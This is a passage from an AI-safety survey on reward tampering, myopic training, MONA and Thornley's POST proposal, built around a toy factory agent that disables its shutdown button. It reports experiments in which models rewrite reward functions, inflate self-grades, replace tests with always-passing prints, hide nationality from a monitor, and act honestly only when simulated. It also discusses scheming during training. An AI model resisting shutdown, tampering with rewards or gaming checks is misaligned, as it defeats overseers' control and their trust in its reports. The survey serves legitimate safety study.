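Operators can also exploit a reward that depends on observations. In *Enter the Matrix* (2017), a simulated robot learned to leave the place where it earned reward, disable its off button and return. The paper proposes a button that switches the robot's observations to a virtual world. To the robot, it seems to keep working and earning reward while people steer the real machine. It loses nothing when they press the button, so it has no reason to disable the button. This would not work on an agent that was scored on its model of the real world and understood what the button did.

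### Scoring the agent's model of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of that model. Hibbard compares this to caring about his dogs, which he can't see or hear but believes are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be well, not merely to look well to him.

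In one of his examples, a switch keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a random one. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next setting. If it watches the switch, it can be certain of three predictions in four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it replaces its observations with ones it chooses, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it keeps watching the switch.

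This agent has two reasons not to tamper with its observations. It gains nothing from false observations, because they don't enter its score, and it loses information it needs to score well. The second reason disappears if the environment is fully predictable and the agent has already learned how it works. Hibbard acknowledges this, and also that he has shown the result for only two examples.

The designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what they care about, for instance "John Smith is healthy". The agent then searches its model for something that fits the description, and it may find nothing or the wrong thing. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model would have simpler problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.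 But a factory agent with an excellent model of both the counter and the widgets could still match the designers' description to the counter.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) agrees that a utility function over the true inner state gives an agent no incentive for self-delusion, while one over the reward signal does. But an agent that learns from evidence which utility function is correct may be able to cheat in another way, by distorting that evidence in favour of a function that is easier to satisfy.

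Hibbard also asks whether an agent would rewrite its own utility function to make delusion attractive. He proves that the agent would not do so if it discounts the future at a constant rate, nothing in the environment can read or write its program, and it changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement. The agent judges each possible change by its present utility function, and a successor with different aims would score no higher on that function. By the same reasoning, the agent has a motive to stop its designers from changing the function.

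### Tampering with the function and with its input

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways an agent can tamper with its reward. The reward function is usually a computer program that turns information about the world into a number. An agent tampers with the function if it changes this program or corrupts the feedback that people use to update it. It tampers with the input if it feeds the program false information.

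Rewriting the counter is input tampering. Editing the reward program so that it always returns 10 is function tampering. If the agent makes tiny, useless widgets that the counter registers as normal, it is gaming a badly chosen reward without tampering.

The running example is a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The agent can correct the function by visiting the user. It can also stand on special tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. A standard reinforcement learning agent uses the tiles to set both rewards to +1 and collects everything.

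Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent judges the future by the reward function it has now, instead of the one it will have later. If θ_t stands for the function installed at step t, an agent choosing at step k maximises:

- **Standard agent:** R(s_{k+1}; θ_{k+1}) + R(s_{k+2}; θ_{k+2}) + …
- **Agent with the current function:** R(s_{k+1}; θ_k) + R(s_{k+2}; θ_k) + …

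If the current reward function counts widgets, the agent gains nothing extra from a future one that always returns 10. But people may still change the function, which changes the agent's aims. On the grid, the agent might push rocks into the goal area and later clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues describe two kinds of agent, one that takes such changes into account when planning and one that does not.

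The first kind of agent predicts that its future actions will serve whatever reward function it has at that time. It tries to preserve its current function so that those actions will still be useful by its current standard. On the grid, it collects rocks and avoids both the user and the special tiles.

The second kind of agent plans as if it will keep pursuing its current reward function, even if someone changes the program. It therefore has no incentive to change the function or preserve it. On the grid, it doesn't go out of its way to avoid the user, so it receives the correction in passing and then collects diamonds. It can be corrected because its plan wrongly predicts what it will do after the correction.

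Suppose the factory's button installs a reward function that gives reward only for standing still, instead of stopping the agent. The probabilities are the same as before, and disabling the button still loses the same amount of material.

| Agent | Leave | Disable |
|---|---|---|
| Expects its aims to change | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 |
| Ignores the change | 2 | 1.8 |

The first agent disables the button because its future self would make no widgets if it stood still. The second leaves the button alone and stands still once someone has pressed it. Its values match those from utility indifference and Q-learning. If disabling the button wasted no material, the second agent would be indifferent between disabling it and leaving it alone.

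Now suppose the button cuts the power. Both agents can foresee that a machine without power makes no widgets, whatever its reward function, so both value Leave at 1.2 and Disable at 1.62. The second design therefore makes an agent indifferent to a change of aims but not to physical shutdown. Designers who rely on this design need a button that works by changing what the agent pursues.

Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two kinds depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. They suggest that some versions of Sarsa naturally resemble the first kind and Q-learning the second. In one experiment by Langlois and Everitt, a Q-learning agent left an off switch alone, but in another it drank whisky that made its later moves erratic. A standard Sarsa agent disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

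In another of their tests, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting the agent act, and aborted the run if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, a method that searches over whole policies for the highest total reward learned to behave honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality.

The guarantees for both kinds of agent require that the reward program affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that it score only states, not itself. If other people can read the program, for example, an agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The guarantee for the first kind also requires that the program carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might change the program to see how the user reacts.

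Another approach has the agent learn the reward its user intends, as in the off-switch game. Under similar assumptions, such an agent influences the user's feedback only to make it more informative. But it may interrogate the user by force to do so, and it may ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent learns the intended reward but ignores the possibility that people will change how it learns. The operators could then replace a faulty learning process without the agent resisting.

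Input tampering needs a separate remedy, because an intact current reward function can still receive false data. In a second version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. A reward function over the whole action-observation history could withhold reward from any agent that visits the place where it gets the pictures. In principle, such a function could reward only one correct sequence of actions, but designers who knew that sequence could program it directly.

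The more practical remedy, following Hibbard, is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs. The reward function then has to interpret how the agent stores those beliefs, so this link also needs protection. Suppose an agent stores 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1). If further training reverses the order of the numbers, the same function rewards the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates such changes may resist improvements to its own model of the world. An agent that ignores them will not, but it may still find beliefs that the reward function interprets incorrectly.

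### When the reward depends on people's preferences

The reward often comes from a person, whose preferences can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models these preferences as a parameter that the AI's actions may alter. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob initially rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. An AI that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them gets −100 + 100 × (n − 1) for showing him conspiracy theories for n steps. With three or more steps, it does best by converting him.

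A more general theorem covers people who have two possible sets of preferences and can switch from the first to the second but not back. If the highest average rating achievable after the switch exceeds the highest achievable without it, an AI with a long enough horizon will cause the switch. Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but creates others, such as the incentive to show clickbait, which pleases users immediately but loses their trust later.

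Judging the whole future by Bob's initial preferences corresponds to using the current reward function. This works well if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him believing them, and draw him back if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

This method also doesn't always leave preferences alone. Another of their characters, Derek, wants to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he rates each step at −10. The AI has no incentive to change Derek's preferences, but it changes them as a side effect of giving him what he first wanted.

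Scoring everything by final preferences is worse, because the AI can gain by manipulating Bob even if it acts only once. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training language models on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery and concealment. Each of the eight objectives they examine either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious. One of the cautious ones allows a policy only if every possible version of the person likes it at least as much as the AI doing nothing, which in Bob's case rules out everything except doing nothing.

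Choosing a finer domain doesn't solve this problem. If each state includes the person's preferences, a function over trajectories can express all eight objectives, but designers still have to decide whether the person's earlier or later judgement counts. The same question arises for a shutdown button if the agent can change its operators' minds about when to press it.

### Experiments on tampering

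Denison and colleagues provided early evidence from language models in 2024. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), they trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function in a new task, though in less than 1% of attempts. Further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour, but the review notes that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

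Africa and Ting tested a simpler form of tampering. They trained two language models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to do a task and then grade their own answers. In some runs the grade was the reward, while in others the models still graded themselves but an external measure set the reward. When Llama-3.1-8B's own grades set its reward for writing summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, quality was about 0.20.

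Only part of the inflated grading came from the reward. On summaries, self-assigned grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Inflation was much smaller, about 0.20, when the task was to classify film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Tampering also sometimes occurred alongside doing the task. The other model, Mistral-7B, inflated its grades for arithmetic while getting 75% of the answers right.

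*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained small reinforcement learning agents with bounded rewards for keeping an internal quantity near a target. When a tampering action was available, all 80 agents tampered, typically dozens of times per episode, and at most 1 in 20 solved the task, compared with 20 out of 20 without it. The best policies the paper calculated tampered only once or twice and still reached the goal, so the agents had learned to tamper far more than their reward justified.

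In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), adding an action that reset part of the reward cut the number of successful training runs from all 20 to 4. Near the end of training, the agents used this action on only 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice. These results are good evidence that the action damaged learning, but weaker evidence that the agents had settled on tampering as a strategy.

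For language models that write code, the reward often depends on tests stored among the files they can edit. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) deliberately gave a model write access to its tests during training, and the model replaced the checks with print statements that always passed. Without such training, rates of tampering vary widely. In *EvilGenie* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to interfere with the test file. It modified the file in 0.7% of cases and deleted it in 3.4% on one set of problems.

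*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave five models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because a test contradicted the instructions. It ran 120 episodes per model and told every model not to edit the test file.

| Model | Episodes with cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |

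The two Claude models reported the contradiction in 238 of their 240 episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated most often but never changed the test file, so in Everitt and colleagues' terms it gamed the reward without tampering with the reward function. A high cheating rate therefore doesn't imply tampering, and banning edits to the tests doesn't stop a model from exploiting what the tests don't check.

Restricting access can prevent tampering when designers know what to protect. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) tested language-model agents on machine-learning projects whose workspace included the evaluation code. The agents often tried to tamper with the evaluator, and locking it eliminated these attempts. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation to hold against every agent, since a sufficiently capable one may find a way around most defences. Locking the evaluator is still useful for present systems,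 but it doesn't remove the agent's incentive to tamper.

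## Rewards limited to the present step or episode

In the factory, interference pays off late. Rewriting the counter takes both working steps, and disabling the button earns nothing until the agent makes the widgets that follow. An agent that ignored later rewards would have no reason to do either. Researchers call such an agent myopic, but they use the word for several different limits on what the agent counts:

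- **Discount factor 0.** This is Sutton and Barto's sense of the word, in which only the next reward counts. Hubinger and a co-author, in *Open Problems in Myopia*, call this agent "time-limited myopic" and treat it as one member of a broader class.
- **Reward within an episode.** Developers often divide training into episodes and reset the environment after each one. The agent adds up its reward from now until the end of the episode, and nothing after that counts.
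- **Approval of single actions.** A person or a program rates each action, and the agent maximises the rating of its present action alone. The discount factor is again 0, but the rating can take expected consequences into account.

### Myopia in the factory

An agent with a discount factor of 0 gives no weight to the rewards it would miss after shutdown, so it has no reason to survive to collect them. It can still have a reason to avoid shutdown if its present reward depends on what happens next. Suppose a transition reward gives the agent 1 point in step 1 if it is still on at the start of step 2. Leave is then worth 0.6 and Disable 0.9, so even a fully myopic agent disables the button.

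In the original example, the agent makes no widgets in step 1, so Leave and Disable both score 0 for a myopic agent. Any penalty for Disable, even 0.01, is enough to make it choose Leave, however many widgets are at stake later. An ordinary agent counts those later widgets, so the penalty had to grow with their number.

A discount factor close to 0 is less reliable. Suppose the agent loses 0.2 in step 1 for the material it uses up in disabling the button, and then makes one widget in each of the next two steps if it runs on, whichever action it took. The values are:

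- Leave: 0.6 × (γ + γ²)
- Disable: −0.2 + 0.9 × (γ + γ²)

Disable is better when 0.3 × (γ + γ²) exceeds 0.2, which happens when γ is above about 0.46. If each working step yields 100 widgets instead of one, that threshold drops to about 0.007.

With no discounting but a fixed cut-off, the values depend on how many steps count:

| Steps counted | Leave | Disable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
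| 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

An episode of two steps is therefore long enough to give the agent a reason to resist. An episode limit protects only against resistance that would benefit the agent after the episode ends. If the operators press the button only between episodes, the agent gets 2 for Leave and 1.8 for Disable, so it leaves the button alone. But it also has no reason to give up any reward to keep the button working for the next episode.

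A fully myopic agent does nothing whose benefit comes later. If ordering the material for its widgets reduced its reward in step 1 by 0.1, it would never order any. One way around this is to train it to imitate a person who plans ahead. Hubinger and his co-author point out that a time-limited myopic imitator would never imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier, though they add that imperfect imitation could still be unsafe. Another is to put the foresight into the reward.

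### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano proposed this second approach in 2014. An agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh may rate an action highly because of its distant effects, but Arthur doesn't need to want those effects.

Arthur's decisions are limited by both his own predictions and Hugh's judgement. In chess, he plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. But Christiano expects mistakes to do less harm than they would in an agent that pursues a goal. If Hugh is too apathetic to rate actions carefully, Arthur becomes a careless worker, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. Christiano would start with weak agents and ordinary overseers, then make both more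 capable together.

Hugh has to choose his ratings with Arthur's uncertainty in mind. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, Arthur takes the detour, because crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99.

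An agent that maximises whatever number Hugh enters could gain by threatening him into entering a high one, even with a discount factor of 0, if the threat worked within the step. Arthur, who is approval-directed, instead considers what Hugh would think of the threat, and Hugh would rate it badly. This protection is weaker if Arthur searches over long plans, because he may find one whose description misleads Hugh. Rating small actions one at a time makes this less likely.

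Giving the reward before the agent carries out its chosen action can also help. *Corrigibility Transformation* uses this timing and proves that, as a result, even an agent that had come to value the reward signal itself would gain nothing by altering its goal or its scoring program.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The agent maximises

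immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the action

for the present step only. The approval reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later, but it must not depend on what actually happens later. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has one only for the state its present action produces and for that action's reward and approval. It may still have a reason to deceive the overseer about the present action, but not to set up a trick that pays off several steps later.

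The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader checked whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

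In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications and then accepted or rejected each one from its own summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher without alerting the monitor, by describing the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The MONA agent reached roughly 0.4, and changing an applicant's nationality made no difference to its score.

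The third setting, Camera Dropbox, comes closest to an off switch. An agent on a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box, so that the run continued and it could push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the contrast from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

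| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0% | 99.9% |

MONA also succeeded when training began with an agent that always blocked the camera. An agent can lack a bad behaviour merely because it never tried it during training, but here the new reward removed a behaviour the agent already had.

As the factory example would suggest, agents with longer horizons were more likely to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, agents with very short horizons often failed at the task, but an intermediate horizon still gave good results. If blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps, the agent could safely look further ahead. Designers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps the shortest harmful plan takes, so they would have to guess low.

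An agent with a short horizon can still carry out some multi-step tricks, because it may make the first move by accident and then find the rest within its horizon. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

### The cost of relying on an overseer's foresight

MONA agents can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Because of this limitation, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for present systems, whose tricks developers can usually detect and correct. They intend it for systems whose plans people can no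 longer judge.

Letting the overseer see results may improve its foresight, but it can undo the protection. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model reached from the agent's summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the copy detected it. They advise letting the overseer predict how useful an action will be without observing what follows. If the overseer instead plays out the whole run and rewards each action by the final result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

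Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with approval from simple learned classifiers, which is closer to what a real project would have. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. Heath also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each configuration once. The result shows how much MONA's success depended on approval that the experimenters calculated from a policy already known to be correct.

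### Whether far-sighted approval restores the incentive

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training offers no clear safety benefit once the approval is good enough to train a capable agent. Take any approval function M(s, a). For any discount factor γ, there is an ordinary reward function whose optimal long-run values are exactly M:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × the highest M(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available in s′

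A far-sighted agent trained on R and a myopic one trained on M therefore prefer the same actions. In the original factory, suppose the overseer's approval of an action equals the number of widgets it expects, so Leave gets 1.2 and Disable gets 1.62. With γ = 1, the equivalent reward for Leave is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 if the agent keeps running, which has probability 0.6, and 1.2 if the operators stop it, which has probability 0.4. The expected reward is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 1.2 = 0, the same as the step 1 reward under the original widget count.

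*Corrigibility Transformation* makes the same point about shutdown. If designers set the discount factor to 0 but use an action's long-run value as its reward, the agent still favours resisting, except that resistance now earns reward directly instead of helping to gain it later. All the rewards below score only the present state and action, and all have a discount factor of 0:

| What the reward for step 1 measures | Leave | Disable | Choice |
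|---|---|---|---|
| Widgets made in step 1 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| The same, minus 0.01 for disabling the button | 0 | −0.01 | Leave |
| Widgets expected over the whole run | 1.2 | 1.62 | Disable |
| Widgets expected if nobody stopped the agent | 2 | 1.8 | Leave |

Basing approval on a well-behaved expert doesn't solve this on its own. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the return an expert would get by taking over after the action, MONA does at least as well as the expert. That is an advantage over imitation, but in the factory it leads the agent to wrongly disable the button, because an expert who never touches the button would still average 1.62 widgets by taking over afterward. The overseer has to disapprove of disabling the button regardless of the forecast return, or leave the chance of shutdown out of the forecast.

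Defenders of approval reply that a simple reward for collecting berries gives an agent reasons to seize resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody intends this. An overseer who rates actions would notice the agent starting to seize resources and disapprove. Small errors in approval therefore usually can't encourage catastrophic plans the way small errors in a reward can, since many separate judgements would all have to favour the same dangerous plan.

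Ngo responds that to train a very capable agent, an overseer must predict the effects of its actions in detail, and that these predictions can themselves mislead the overseer. He imagines an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the later ones, then reads the propaganda in its prediction and is influenced by it. Ngo thinks predictions too vague to have this effect will usually also be too vague for training the agent on tasks like building a rocket, where an early choice of bolt matters months later.

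He also considers it a serious handicap to judge actions before seeing their results. A trainer who can wait for the reply to an email doesn't need to know in advance whether the email was a good one. Defenders accept that judging actions in advance makes the overseer's work harder, but hope to keep the overseer more capable than the agent, for instance by having other AI systems assist it.

Ngo's equivalence shows that a bad approval function is as bad as the corresponding reward function, but it doesn't show that people make the same mistakes when they write the two. In the factory example, an overseer can refuse to approve of disabling the button without calculating how many widgets are at stake, whereas the designer of an ordinary reward needs a penalty that outweighs them all. It is much less clear whether overseers could recognise subtler interference. The MONA experiments don't test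 this, because the experimenters knew in advance what the bad behaviour would be.

### Training that looks beyond the step

Setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee that the whole training process ignores later rewards. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with a game that an agent plays against its own previous choice, which it can't observe:

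| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the present step, but it lowers the next reward by 1. A myopic agent should defect, and simple learners with a discount factor of 0 did. Cooperation here suggests that the agent is giving up present reward for later reward.

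Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although every learner was myopic. Each learner's own learning rule doesn't favour cooperation, but the selection between learners does, because a learner that usually cooperates has probably cooperated on the previous step and so tends to be receiving rewards from the better row of the table when the procedure compares scores.

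The same thing could happen in the factory. Suppose the material is charged in step 1, and developers train many myopic copies but keep those that make the most widgets in step 3. Copies that disable the button average 0.9 widgets in that step, compared with 0.6 for copies that leave it alone. Developers apply similar selection when they choose among finished models by how much they achieve on long tasks.

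Some learners cooperated without outer selection. In three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent tended to repeat its last choice, so its estimate for defecting came mostly from steps that followed a defection, which made defecting look worse than it was.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited whichever learner came next. In most cases this brought cooperation close to the level seen without selection, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and very frequent selection. The remedy didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training had made users' interests shift faster and further.

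*Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019) offers a more general way to think about these results, though Demski describes his ideas as very rough intuitions. An agent's strategy can affect its payoff through more than one channel. In game theory, for instance, it does so through the agent's moves and through what other players know about the strategy. The usual definition of equilibrium has each player improve its strategy through the first channel while treating the second as fixed. A myopic learner similarly adjusts to the effect of its action on the present reward and ignores the effect on later ones. Population-based training lets effects on later rewards shape the agent again, even though the discount factor had excluded them, so designers have to check every part of the process that adjusts or selects the agent.

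### What agents learn from short episodes

An agent may come to care about later effects even if nothing in training rewards them. The reward determines which behaviour training reinforces, but different goals can produce the same behaviour. Ngo and his critics agree that myopic training isn't particularly likely to produce an agent that thinks myopically. To predict a far-sighted overseer's approval, an agent may have to work out the long-term effects of its actions, and it could then use that ability for goals of its own.

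Whether an agent needs to learn what the shutdown button does depends on its task. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a myopic agent can act optimally without learning how its actions change the world, but an agent that reliably achieves goals with many steps must have learned this. An agent rewarded only for the widgets it makes in the present step therefore needn't learn what the button does, but one that has to match an overseer's forecasts for the whole run probably needs to.

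Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* examines whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. It argues that the purpose of short episodes matters as well as their length. If developers use short episodes to teach a model to optimise for the long term, Carlsmith expects the model to be more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, much as it would with long episodes. MONA's far-sighted approval seems to fit this description. *Corrigibility Transformation* is more optimistic. It suggests that myopia may be the default, with long-term goals appearing only if something in training rewards them, but adds that nobody can be certain what happens inside a neural network.

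Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise create. A model may already have long-term aims from earlier training, or from developers' efforts to give it a stable character, and it could use tricks that its later training never rewarded. Good behaviour during short episodes wouldn't reveal these aims. If disabling the shutdown button gains nothing before the episode ends, an agent that cares only about the episode will leave it alone, but so will an agent with longer plans that wants its developers to keep it as it is.

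## Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

The widget agent disables its button because it ranks a full run above an interrupted one. Thornley proposes training agents that make no such comparison. They would satisfy a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, which has two parts:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories that end in shutdown after the same number of steps.
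2. It has no preference between any two trajectories that end after different numbers of steps.

A factory agent of this kind prefers a full run with 2 widgets to a full run with 1. But it has no preference between an interrupted run and a full one, whether the full run makes 2 widgets or 2,000.

Thornley intends POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent either the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. Both depend on complicated human judgements. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating users counts as resisting, but avoiding it by satisfying them doesn't. POST depends only on the length of the run, which trainers can easily observe.

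### A ranking with gaps

"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered the two, and it lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Thornley gives the example of an ice cream customer who chooses at random between pistachio and mint, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint.

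No single utility function can represent these preferences. Let S be an interrupted run with no widgets, L₁ a full run with 1 widget and L₂ a full run with 2. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, then u(S) = u(L₁) and u(S) = u(L₂), so u(L₁) = u(L₂). But the agent prefers L₂ to L₁, which requires u(L₂) > u(L₁). The agent's preferences therefore violate the Completeness axiom. Thornley instead gives each trajectory length its own utility function. These functions still score trajectories, but comparing scores across lengths doesn't determine which trajectory the agent would choose.

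This lack of preference remains however much one trajectory improves, unlike the exact tie that a fixed value for being off can create. Thornley's theorem that useful agents will usually care about the button assumes Completeness, so it doesn't apply to these agents.

### From random choice to neutrality

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between long and short runs need not disable its button half the time, because agents in the real world never choose between a run that is certain to be short and one that is certain to be long. Whatever the widget agent does, its operators might or might not stop it. A competent agent also never gives a possible length a probability of zero, because under the usual rules for updating beliefs, no evidence could later raise that probability.

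Both actions therefore lead to what Thornley calls same-length lotteries, which give positive probability to the same set of lengths. The next step is to show that a POST agent has preferences only between such lotteries. If two lotteries have no lengths in common, the agent doesn't prefer any result of one to any result of the other, so it has no basis for preferring either lottery.

Lotteries that share only some lengths are harder. Suppose an agent prefers making more money in runs of the same length, and three equally likely possibilities determine what each lottery gives:

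| Lottery | Possibility 1 | Possibility 2 | Possibility 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
| B | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| C | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| D | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| E | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| F | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

The agent seems to have a good reason to prefer A to B, because in two of the three possibilities A gives more money in a run of the same length, and in the third the agent has no preference. But it has the same reason to prefer B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A, so an agent that always acted on this reason would have circular preferences. Thornley concludes that an agent whose preferences are neither circular nor arbitrary has no preference between lotteries that share only some of their possible run lengths.

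If an ice cream shop picks flavours by spinning a wheel, a customer with no preference between the flavours won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. A POST agent that treats trajectory lengths the same way satisfies what Thornley calls Neutrality, meaning that it never gives up anything to shift probability from one length to another. More precisely, when choosing between two same-length lotteries, the agent always picks the one that is better given some length and at least as good given every other.

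In the factory, the comparison looks like this:

| Action | Widgets in a short run | Widgets in a long run | Chance of a long run | Expected widgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Disable | 0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.62 |

Leave is as good as Disable in a short run and better in a long one, so a neutral agent leaves the button alone, even though Disable has the higher expected number of widgets. The chance of a long run does not affect the decision. The agent makes the same choice if a long run yields 200 widgets after Leave and 199.8 after Disable, so a larger penalty is unnecessary.

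The argument requires that resisting shutdown use up some of the agent's resources. If disabling the button wasted no material, Neutrality wouldn't determine whether the agent disables it. Thornley expects resistance almost always to use up some time, energy or computing power, and notes that even a weak aversion to resisting would help. In the factory example, a penalty of 0.01 widgets would be enough to make the agent prefer leaving the button alone.

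An agent can also block shutdown by accident, for instance by building a storeroom on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient place. Thornley recommends having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

A harder exception arises when the agent learns something from surviving. Suppose it would treat surviving after disabling the button as evidence of its own power, and would therefore expect 10 widgets in a long run after Disable. Disable is then better in a long run, and Neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley expects that surviving after Leave would raise the agent's expectations even more, because it would suggest that the operators want the work to continue. That is plausible for agents already sure of their abilities, but less so for one still learning what it can do.

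### Planning without influence over shutdown

Neutrality leaves many ordinary decisions open. Suppose the agent can either make 1 widget now and none later, or spend this step improving its machine and make 3 widgets in the next. The first option gives more widgets if the run ends after this step (1 rather than 0), but the second gives more if the run lasts another step (3 rather than 1).

Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, for such cases. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility among runs of the same length, and adds further conditions for comparing gains across lengths. The agent then chooses the option with the highest total of

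weight of a short run × value in a short run + weight of a long run × value in a long run

This agent uses weights that stay the same whatever it does, whereas an ordinary agent would use the probabilities that result from its own action. Thornley builds the weights into the utility functions. With equal weights of 1, making a widget now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and improving the machine scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent improves the machine. If designers expect long runs to be rare, they can train the agent to give those runs less weight.

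The agent behaves as if it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown, though it doesn't have to believe this. Unlike an agent with utility indifference, it can care about what happens in short runs, and might give up some output to make sure its machinery stops safely after the shutdown button is pressed. But it won't give up 0.01 widgets for a repair whose only effect is to make the button more likely to work.

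### The DReST reward

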